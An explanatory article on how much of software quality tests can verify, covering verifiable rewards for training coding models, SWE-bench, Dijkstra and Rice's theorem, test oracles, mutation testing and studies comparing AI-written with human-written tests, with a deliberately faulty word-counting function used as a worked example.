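# How much of software quality tests and execution can verify

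## Software quality, tests, and the claim that code is easy to verify

Software quality is the degree to which a program meets the needs of the people who use it, own it and maintain it. Developers judge it by reading the code, running it and watching people use it. Automatic checks rely mostly on running the program, usually in tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and automatically checks the result. The tests a program must pass make up its test suite. Because a computer can run a suite thousands of times without human help, AI researchers often call programming a "verifiable" task, meaning that a machine can score a model's practice attempts. People disagree about how much of software quality such a score covers.

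### A function and three tests

Suppose someone asks for a small function that takes a list of words and returns every word that occurs more than once, listing each only once. This statement of what the program must do is its specification. A programmer writes the function in Python and adds three tests, each on a line that begins with `assert`.

```python
def repeated(words):
    found = []
    for i, word in enumerate(words):
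        if word in words[:i]:
            found.append(word)
    return found

assert repeated(["tea", "milk"]) == []
assert repeated(["tea", "milk", "tea"]) == ["tea"]
assert repeated(["tea", "milk", "tea", "milk"]) == ["tea", "milk"]
```

The function compares each word in the list with the words before it and, if it finds a match, adds the word to the result. All three tests pass.

An oracle is the means of deciding whether a run's output is right. In these tests, it is the list to the right of the double equals sign, which the programmer worked out by hand. A trusted older program or a person who looks at the output can also serve as the oracle. For many programs, though, nobody has an easy way to tell what the right output is, which testers call the oracle problem.

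Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. The tests here run every line and both branches of the `if`, so coverage is complete, but the function is still wrong. Given a list with "tea" three times, it returns "tea" twice, because the second and third "tea" each come after another "tea". This function is a false accept, a wrong program that passes its test suite.

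The suite can also fail a correct program, which is called a false reject. Another programmer might write a version that returns its words in alphabetical order. The specification allows any order, so the program is correct, but it fails the third test, which expects "tea" before "milk".

### What quality includes

The 2023 edition of the quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC 25010:2023, lists nine characteristics of quality. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces it unchanged.

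| Characteristic | Plain meaning | What a run of the program can show |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | It has the functions that people need, and they give accurate results | Accuracy on the chosen inputs; a missing function only if someone thought to test for it |
| Performance efficiency | It keeps within limits of time, memory and other resources | A measurement, for a chosen workload and machine |
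| Compatibility | It exchanges data with other products and runs beside them without harm | Success or failure with the products in the trial |
| Interaction capability | People can learn it, operate it and avoid mistakes | Little, unless people take part in the run |
| Reliability | It keeps working over a period and recovers from failures | Behaviour over the length of the trial, under the faults that testers provoke |
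| Security | It protects data and withstands attackers | A weakness, if an attack succeeds; a failed attack rules out only itself |
| Maintainability | Maintainers can change it cheaply and without breaking it | Almost nothing; the evidence lies in the code and in later changes to it |
| Flexibility | It adapts to new requirements, surroundings and loads | Installation and behaviour under load, but not the response to requirements that nobody has yet stated |
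| Safety | It avoids endangering life, health, property or the environment | The response to hazards that someone thought to simulate |

The standard sorts kinds of measurement, rather than the characteristics themselves, into inspection of the code and documents without running the system, tests of the running system, and observation of real or simulated use. It divides the characteristics into forty subcharacteristics in all. One of these corresponds to functional correctness in the usual sense, that a program gives the specified output for the inputs it is meant to handle. In a payroll program, though, that one may matter more than most of the others combined.

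A run can measure performance, for example, but only in part. When no word repeats, the function above compares every word with all the words before it. A list of 1,000 words then takes about half a million comparisons, and a list of a million words about 500 billion. Timing the function on the short list gives an accurate result for that list, but somebody must time several lengths to see how steeply the running time grows. Somebody must also decide what counts as fast enough. The draft companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), sets no general pass marks because acceptable values depend on the kind of product and its users' needs.

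### The right product

A program can meet its specification and still not do what its user needs. Suppose a teacher asked for the function in order to find overused words in essays. Python treats "The" and "the" as different words, so the function does not count them as a repeat. The fault is in the specification, which does not mention capital letters, so tests based on it would not catch the problem.

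The software engineer Barry Boehm, quoted in LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation*, used the question "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. Verification checks a program against its specification, while validation checks it against what users need. The engineers' association IEEE (2004), in its standard on the subject, requires checking both that each product of development conforms to its requirements and that the software serves its intended use. Software succeeds at validation when it has requirements fit, meaning that it does what its users and owners need, whether or not anyone wrote those needs down. Meeting every written requirement may still not impress users. According to a note in the ISO/IEC draft, they do not typically regard a system that merely satisfies its requirements as high-quality.

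### The claim that code is verifiable

In AI research, "verifiable" has a narrower meaning that comes from the needs of training. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task in the 1980s was whether someone could write down its rules. For today's AI, he argued, the best predictor is whether a machine can check the result, because a model can then practise. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy gave three conditions for practice. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. Karpathy listed code and mathematics among the tasks that progress fast for this reason.

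The three-test function meets all these conditions. A fresh copy of the files resets it, the tests finish in a fraction of a second, and pass or fail serves as a score. In an April 2026 post that Willison also reproduced, Karpathy used the same argument to explain why coding agents had improved so much faster than voice assistants. (A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it submits a result.) He also gave a second cause, that businesses pay more for coding, so the largest share of the laboratories' staff works on it. Even by his account, then, the fast progress in coding reflects more than how verifiable code is.

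The AI researcher Jason Wei made the idea into a rule. Under what Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, called "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: checking a solution takes seconds;
- scale: many checks can run at once;
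- low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond right and wrong.

A single pass or fail result doesn't provide the last property, a continuous reward, but Wei noted that averaging results over many examples does. Karpathy's list has no equivalent of the fourth property, low noise, because he requires a score but doesn't specify how accurate it must be. False accepts and false rejects are noise in Wei's sense.

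Wei's argument starts from tasks that are harder to do than to check, such as solving a sudoku. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, he wrote, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. He did not extend this to all code, since checking another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Reading code for errors is tedious, but if someone writes test cases with what Wei called "ample coverage" in advance, anyone can check any solution quickly.

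### One training step

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. When a program computes the score automatically, for instance from whether all tests passed, the score is a verifiable reward. By Karpathy's account of December 2025, which Willison quoted, training on such rewards had become a major new stage in the making of language models during that year. With the function above as the task, one step could go like this:

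1. **Task.** The training software draws a task from a large collection and gives the model the specification. It keeps the three tests back.
2. **Attempts.** The model writes, say, eight versions of the function. They differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random.
3. **Test run.** The software runs the three tests on each version, in a separate and disposable copy of the environment.
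4. **Score.** A version that passes every test gets 1, and any other gets 0. Suppose that three of the eight pass.
5. **Update.** In one common method the software subtracts the average score, 3/8 or 0.375, from each score. The three that passed now stand at +0.625 and the five that failed at −0.375. The software then adjusts the model's parameters so that versions with positive numbers become more probable and versions with negative numbers less so.

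In symbols, with *x* for the task, *yᵢ* for attempt *i*, *rᵢ* for its score, *r̄* for the average score and *p* for the probability that the model gives to an attempt, the parameters move in the direction of

Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*),

where ∇ log *p* is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the probability of that attempt fastest. If all eight versions pass, or all eight fail, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The software then draws the next task, and no person need take part at any point.

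The test suite affects this formula only through *rᵢ*. If one of the three passing versions has the fault with the triple "tea", it gets the same +0.625 as a correct program. A correct version that fails the tests because it sorts its output alphabetically gets −0.375.

### Timbs's objection

The software engineer Michael Timbs, in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, accepts nearly all of this but objects to the word "verify". He argues that compilers, tests and proofs make software highly checkable, but that people use "verify" to imply that somebody can show the system is the right one for the real world and will stay right as the world changes. This is close to Boehm's distinction, except that what Timbs calls verifiability includes what Boehm called validation. Timbs argues that even a formal proof establishes only that a program satisfies its specification.

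Timbs gives three conditions under which reinforcement learning does well: the environment is well defined, the objective is unambiguous, and a higher reward means a better result. He holds that software engineering meets none of them, because requirements shift, a program must be maintainable and secure as well as correct, and any score is a proxy for what people want. In one of his examples, a product manager asks that users "should be able to save". The request doesn't specify what happens offline, whether and how long the program retries, or which version to keep when two people save at once. An engineer has to make these choices, and they determine what users experience. In his other example, one engineer fixes a bug by finding the cause and simplifying the design, while another adds an exception for user number 543. Both fixes pass the tests, but the exception makes the program harder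 to understand and extend.

Timbs anticipates the reply that trainers can add more to the reward, such as speed limits, penalties for complexity or formal specifications. He agrees that this helps, but says somebody must first decide which properties matter, which he considers the hard part of engineering. He does not claim that software is unverifiable in principle or harder than other branches of engineering. He argues from reasoning and examples and provides no measurements.

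Wei and Timbs agree that tests are quick and that training improves whatever the tests measure. They disagree about Wei's fourth property, how closely test results correlate with program quality, which can be studied empirically.

### How a SWE-bench task works

Much of that evidence comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of programming tasks for language models. The tasks come from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue" there. A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge into the program if they accept it.

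The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, which suggests the developer had added tests for the fix. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before and passed after, which they call a fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks that would not install or run, which left 2,294, about one pull request in forty.

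The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and must return a patch. It does not get the tests or the reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task. The grading software applies the model's patch and runs two kinds of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch fixes the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix, check whether it breaks anything else. About 60% of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that the issue is fixed is often a single test. The median number of further tests is 51.

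All of the tests must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch therefore count equally as failures.

Jimenez and colleagues analysed a model's failed attempt to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. Sphinx formatted one section wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A grading test that ran the program with the setting off exposed the mistake. The researchers also warned against relying on such tests alone, because they found that model-written code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human solutions.

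Most published scores refer to a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified. Three annotators assessed whether each candidate task was solvable and had a clear issue and suitable tests. 500 tasks passed, though later audits still found errors in the grading. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of these tasks within an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain also pointed out that the grading uses only tests from the files that the original pull request touched, so it can miss damage that the project's other tests would catch.

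Other teams have since applied the recipe to more languages and longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). Software can now do much of the work of building the tasks. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that turned 269 of 671 GitHub issues into working tasks for evaluation or training, at an average cost of 4.5 US cents each.

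## What theory says a finite set of tests can show

One more test, with "tea" three times in the list, would have exposed the fault in the word function. Ruling out every possible fault would usually take far more tests than any computer can run. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use tests to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". He based this on a calculation about a machine at his university, whose circuits multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ (about 18 million billion) multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

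At a billion tests a second, the same job would now take about seven months. But today's programs usually work with 64-bit integers, and a function of two of those has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at that rate would take roughly 10²² years. A billion computers working together would still need about ten trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The word function can't be tested on every input at any speed, because a list of words can have any length and so there are infinitely many possible inputs.

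Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two. A test shows whether the program is correct for the input it tries, and a tester can try every input of a function that has few enough of them. A function of a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take four seconds to test at the speed above. A third exception arises when the tester knows something about how the program works. If a tester knows that a function computes some straight line *ax* + *b*, two correct results at different points prove that it is the right line. Without such knowledge, no finite suite can rule out a program that looks up the tested inputs in a table and returns nonsense for all others.

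Dijkstra concluded that programmers must use the internal structure of a program to show that it is correct. He added that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly *pᴺ*. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### Rice's theorem

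Access to the code does not remove every limit. In his doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property of behaviour. The theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, including correctness. A short argument shows why:

1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for any program, whether it correctly returns the repeated words of every list.
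2. Take any program *P* and any input *x*. Write a new program *Q* that receives a list, runs *P* on *x*, discards the result, and then finds the repeated words by a correct method.
3. If *P* stops on *x*, then *Q* gives the right answer for every list. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never answers and so is incorrect.
4. The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* stops on *x*. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can work this out for every *P* and *x*.

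The same construction works for other properties of behaviour. If a program that never answers has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and never errs. A useful tool can answer "don't know" or raise some false alarms. People can also prove particular programs correct, sometimes with a computer to check the proof. For instance, the word function becomes correct if it is changed to add a word only when that word has occurred before *and* is not yet in `found`. A word that occurs once is then never added, and a word that occurs more often is added at its second occurrence and not again, because it is already in `found`. This proof covers lists of every length.

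A related result, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, makes Dijkstra's asymmetry precise. If some procedure can confirm a property of behaviour in every program that has it, then for each such program, a finite number of inputs and outputs must be enough to guarantee the property. "Returns a wrong answer for some list" meets this condition, because one wrong answer proves it. "Returns the right answer for every list" does not, because a program could give any finite number of right answers and still be wrong on another list. "Never stops on this input" also fails the condition, because a program that is still running may stop later.

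### The rule of three

Tests can still provide evidence about how often a program fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that its users give it, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from that use. The chance that all *n* runs succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a long record without failures is improbable. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

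(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 1 failure in 100 runs requires about 300 runs without a failure, a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 (29,956 by the exact formula), and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 requires about 3,000,000. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one tester in twenty would see no failures in that many runs. It isn't the probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound.

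The rule applies only to inputs drawn at random, and programmers choose most test inputs by hand. A typical SWE-bench task has about 52 tests. Even if these were random draws from real use, passing them all would only bound the failure rate at about 5.6%. The draws must also match the use in question. Random draws from students' essays would expose the fault in the word function almost at once, since nearly every essay contains "the" at least three times, but draws from short shopping lists might never expose it. A low failure rate in ordinary use also gives little protection against an attacker, who searches for an input that causes a failure.

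A person or an automated check must also detect every failure among the 30,000 runs, and the program must stay the same throughout. A repair produces a different program, so the tester must start counting again.

### Software that must almost never fail

For some software, even a very low bound on the probability of failure is too high. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, examines the requirements for systems such as aircraft controls. These typically allow a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ limit for a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

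Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. In the first, developers remove faults one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to about 0.0008 with six removed. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

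The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote on their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent, because different programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing directly for such shared failures would again take impossibly long. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a tester who ran them for a century would probably never see it happen.

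They acknowledged an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need only 16 days of testing. The exception does not cover flight controls, which read their inputs ten or more times a second. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case.

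Life-critical software may still be reliable enough, but tests can't establish that it is. Most software has much looser requirements. If one failure in 10,000 uses of a booking site is acceptable, a computer can easily do the 30,000 runs needed, as long as it can also check the results.

### When nobody knows the right answer

That judgement needs an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so an incomplete oracle may reject correct behaviour. A suite can accept a wrong program either because it never tried an input that causes the failure, or because it tried one and its unsound oracle accepted the result. Adding test inputs helps only with the first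 problem.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs written to find an answer that nobody has. A weather simulation's developers, for example, cannot look up the correct output. Barr and colleagues classify the other ways to judge a program's output by what the judgment is based on. Testers can check the output against a formal specification, if somebody has written one. Some failures, such as crashes, are obvious without a specification. Otherwise, testers can derive expected results from other material, such as an older version of the program, or ask a person to judge the output.

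Each of these has weaknesses. Tests that compare a program with its older version rely on the old behaviour being right, as do SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests. A second program, written independently, can serve as an oracle, but Knight and Leveson's result implies that the two programs may agree because they share a mistake. People also make mistakes. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, a tool proposed general rules about the behaviour of Java programs, and people misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

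*Metamorphic testing* checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing*, with examples including a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to check whether a route is the shortest. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. And if the shortest route from *c* to *a* passes through *b*, the shortest distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must add up to the total. If the program's answers break either rule, the program is wrong, though the test doesn't show which answer is wrong.

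In another of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25. The method uses this success to choose new tests, which check that the neighbours, 18 and 40, are at positions 5 and 7. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips an element whenever it moves to the upper half.

The same idea works on the word function. Given "tea", "milk", "tea", it returns "tea". Adding another "tea" at the end should not change the result, whatever the right result is, but the function then returns "tea" twice. A tester can apply this rule to thousands of real essays without working out the answers by hand.

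Passing such a check proves less than failing it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule about adding another "tea" because its answer never changes. Finding valid rules also requires knowing the subject well. The rule about reversing a route, for example, is false in a city with one-way streets. Barr and colleagues call discovering such rules automatically the biggest challenge in the field.

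### What each kind of evidence can reveal

In the last examples, a single output looked fine until the tester compared it with another. Some qualities show up only in such comparisons, and others do not show up in a program's runs at all.

| Evidence that can reveal a fault | Qualities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Right output, no crash, no forbidden action | The word function returns "tea" twice |
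| A comparison of several runs | Secrecy, average response time, growth of running time | A list ten times as long takes a hundred times as long |
| The text of the code | Readability, absence of duplication, truthful names | A variable called `found` holds the words still to be checked |
| The world outside | Requirements fit, compliance with the law | The teacher wants "The" and "the" counted as one word |

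Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out the difference between one run and several. They call the sequence of states in one execution a trace, and they describe a whole system by the set *T* of all its possible traces. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the system has the property if every one of its traces is acceptable:

*T* ⊆ *P*.

"The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a property of this kind, since one bad run proves a violation. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if its traces, taken together, form one of them:

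*T* ∈ **H**.

Secrecy is their main example. Suppose that a clinic's website displays "12 appointments free". This run alone can't reveal whether the number depends on a patient's secret diagnosis. A tester has to run the program again with the same public inputs and a different diagnosis. If the number changes, someone outside can learn about the diagnosis from it. One version of the requirement says that for any two traces *t* and *t*′ in *T*,

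if *t*[0] =ʟ *t*′[0], then *t* ≈ʟ *t*′.

Here *t*[0] is the first state of a trace, and the small ʟ means "as far as a user with low clearance can see". If two runs look alike to this user at the start, they must look alike throughout.

Checking runs one at a time can miss a leak. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not reveal it. A programmer then writes a version that always outputs the secret bit, which does reveal it. The original system allowed each of this version's runs, so a test that only checks whether an output is permitted will always pass. A tester can find the leak in two runs by changing the secret bit and comparing the outputs.

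Such comparisons are also tests that a machine can run. They have the same limits as other tests, because a comparison that finds no problem covers only the two runs compared, and there are far more pairs of runs than inputs. A service's average response time over all its runs is even harder to check. No finite number of slow runs strictly disproves a claim that the average is good, so testers must estimate the average from a sample.

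### Programs with identical behaviour

Readability belongs to the text of the code, and a simple argument shows that ordinary tests can't measure it. Here is another version of the original word function:

```python
def repeated(a):
    b, c = [], 0
    while c < len(a):
        d = 0
        while d < c:
            if a[d] == a[c]:
                b += [a[c]]; d = c
            d += 1
        c += 1
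    return b
```

It returns the same result as the original for every list of words, including the wrong result for three "tea"s. Most programmers would find it much harder to read. A black-box test runs a program without looking at its code, so a suite's verdict depends only on the outputs:

verdict(*P*) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), …, *P*(*xₙ*)),

where *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the chosen inputs and *g* is whatever rule turns the outputs into a verdict. If two programs *P* and *Q* give the same output for every input, their verdicts must be the same, however many tests the suite has. Since the two can differ in readability, no such verdict can measure it. In the training step of the previous section, both versions would get the same score, so the reward would give the model no reason to prefer the readable one.

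The argument depends on what counts as behaviour. Barr and colleagues include running time, heat and power among the things that a test may observe. Running time does distinguish the two versions, because Python runs the nested loops of the second much more slowly than the built-in search of the first. But speed is not a measure of readability, and unreadable code is often fast. In compiled languages, even this difference can disappear. If a programmer removes the comments and replaces every local variable's name with a meaningless letter, the compiler will normally produce the same machine instructions, and no measurement of the running program could then distinguish the clear source from the obscure one.

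The argument does not apply to tools that analyze the source code either. A program can count nested loops or flag one-letter names, but someone has to show that these measures match what readers find difficult. The argument also does not rule out a statistical link between test results and readability. If careful programmers tend to write code that is both readable and correct, test results will carry some information about readability across many programs, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

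Maintainability concerns what happens when someone changes the code, so tests run after a change can also provide evidence about it. Suppose two programmers must each make the function ignore capital letters, one starting from the clear version and the other from the obscure one. Tests on the changed programs can reveal differences that no test on the originals could. The results depend on the programmers' work as well as the original code, so a fair comparison needs many programmers or many changes.

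Readable structure also affects how much people can know about a program's correctness. Dijkstra observed that how far people can establish correctness depends critically on the program's internal structure, as well as on its specification and behaviour. The short proof for the corrected word function worked because a reader could follow what `found` contains at each step. Someone could prove the same fact about a corrected version of the obscure program, but only after working out what `b`, `c` and `d` are for.

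## How many wrong programs pass their tests

Theory shows that a finite test suite can miss faults, but not how many faults real suites miss. To measure this, researchers need programs they know are wrong from evidence other than a failed test. The easiest way to get them is to deliberately add faults to a working program.

### Planted faults

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, and mutation testing measures how many mutants a suite notices. The corrected word function can serve as the working program:

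```python
def repeated(words):
    found = []
    for i, word in enumerate(words):
        if word in words[:i] and word not in found:
            found.append(word)
    return found
```

The procedure has four steps:

1. A tool runs the test suite on the program, which must pass.
2. The tool makes many copies and changes one thing in each, following fixed rules such as "replace `and` with `or`" or "delete a condition".
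3. It runs the suite on every mutant. If any test fails, the suite has *killed* that mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant *survives*.
4. A programmer looks at the survivors and adds tests that would kill them.

The three original tests have these results on three mutants:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed: the first test gets "tea" and "milk" instead of an empty list |
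| `words[:i]` becomes `words[1:i]` | Killed: the second test gets an empty list instead of "tea" |
| `and word not in found` disappears | Survives |

The surviving version is the faulty function from the start. A fourth test with three "tea"s catches it. Coverage was already complete without this test, so the coverage figure could not show that a test was missing.

The usual summary is the mutation score:

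score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The score here is 2/3 before the fourth test and 3/3 after it. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. The university course notes *Lecture 2* give the example of a function that returns *a* if *a* < *b* and *b* otherwise. Changing < to ≤ affects which variable is returned only when the two are equal, so the result is always the same. By Rice's theorem, no tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people must examine some surviving mutants by hand. Many mutants that a test could kill aren't worth a test either. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable.

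The method also treats the original program as correct. If someone wrote tests for the faulty word function by copying down whatever it returned, including "tea" twice, those tests could kill enough mutants to get a high score, but the corrected program would fail them.

### Coverage, mutants and real faults

Mutation testing needs a run of the test suite for every mutant, while measuring coverage needs only one. Coverage would therefore be the more efficient measure if it predicted how many faults a suite catches. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether it does in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using mutants to measure effectiveness. According to their conclusions, quoted on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness. But suites with more tests usually have higher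 coverage, and they also caught more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell to low or moderate.

They also found that stricter kinds of coverage gave no better insight than simpler ones. They recommended using coverage to find untested parts of a program, but not as a target for quality.

In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a researcher in mutation analysis objected to how people online had read Inozemtseva and Holmes's result. Coverage correlated strongly with mutation score, and the correlation weakened only among suites of equal size. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers usually have one suite and want to know how good it is, rather than several to choose between. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than stricter coverage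 measures did. So a developer with 30% coverage has good reason to worry, but raising coverage from 85% to 95% may gain little, especially if the new tests check almost nothing.

All these results count mutants, which matter only if they resemble the mistakes programmers make. Andrews and two co-authors (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reported a larger comparison, using 357 real faults from five open-source programs with a total of 321,000 lines of code, and both developers' test suites and automatically generated ones. Suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, and this held independently of coverage.

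Suite size complicates this result too. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found that mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection among suites of matched size, as cited in Leith's *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026). The suites with the highest scores still tended to find more real faults than others of their size. A mutation score can therefore help rank suites, but a score of 60% doesn't mean a suite catches 60% of real faults.

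### Tests written by AI

Coding agents now write many tests themselves, and two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about the quality of these tests.

Leith took the more favourable view. He mainly studied Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written Extractor from scratch under his direction, and it had 1,423 tests. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or changed tests, nobody had directly asked for them. Leith compared samples of these tests with samples from two large, mostly human-written Python projects, the web framework Django and the data library Pandas.

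He ran each test on the code as it was before the change that the test accompanied, and 96.6% of the Extractor tests, 97.7% of the Django tests and 95.4% of the Pandas tests failed. He then planted faults in the lines that each change had touched. The Extractor tests caught 53.2% of these mutants, the Django tests 48.0% and the Pandas tests 45.0%. The whole Extractor suite caught 58.8% of mutants from anywhere in the program, compared with 58.3% for a similarly sized part of Django. So the AI-written tests did about as well as the human ones, but both suites missed about four in ten mutants, though some of those may be equivalent.

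The figures above 95% overstate how well the tests check results. If a change adds a new function, restoring the old code removes that function, and any test that calls it will fail, even one that checks nothing about the result. Leith also had AI agents judge the design of each test, and confirmed the serious defects by hand. Of seven Extractor tests with weak assertions, five had counted as effective under the first method. He rated six of 298 Extractor tests critically defective, compared with five of 342 in Django and one of 344 in Pandas.

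One of these six shows how a test can look convincing and still check nothing useful. The function looks up a file by its exact path first and accepts a partial match only as a last resort. The test was meant to show that the exact match takes priority, but its data contained only one file, so both rules gave the same answer. Leith deleted the exact-match step from the program, and the test still passed.

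*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examines changes to 86,156 test files in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 GitHub projects. A program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted them by type. It classed a change as weak if it had no assertions, or only checks such as whether a value exists, whether a condition is true or whether the code called another function. It classed a change as strong if, for instance, it compared a result with an expected value. By this measure, 80.2% of the changes were weak.

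Both results can be true, because the studies measured different things. Leith examined whether a test fails when the code is wrong, while Banik and colleagues examined whether certain text appears in the lines an agent added. Suppose a file already contains a loop that checks the word function on a list of examples, and an agent adds the triple "tea" to the list. That is a useful test, but the change counts as weak because the added line contains no assertion. Some tests also need no assertion, because they fail if the code crashes.

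For this reason, Banik and colleagues reported new files separately. The share of these with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex contributed 65% of all pull requests, so it strongly influenced the overall figure. Their data also ends in July 2025, while Leith's main results cover Claude models from February 2026 onwards. He left out earlier models because their tests seemed much worse. In the Quay project, which runs a service for storing software packages, he judged 10.3% of tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier to be critically defective, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

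Banik and colleagues didn't compare agents with people, so their 80.2% doesn't show that agents write weaker tests than people do. Leith did, but he studied one programming language and one family of models, and mainly his own tool, so his result may not hold for agents in general. The two papers overlap most closely in Claude Code's new files, and even there Banik and colleagues counted a third of the files as having no strong oracle.

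Agents may also write tests to learn what the code does. The review *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind metamorphic testing) with agents on SWE-bench tasks. Many of the agents' tests served more to show the agent what the code did than to check it against firm expectations. The agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and asking for more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the results.

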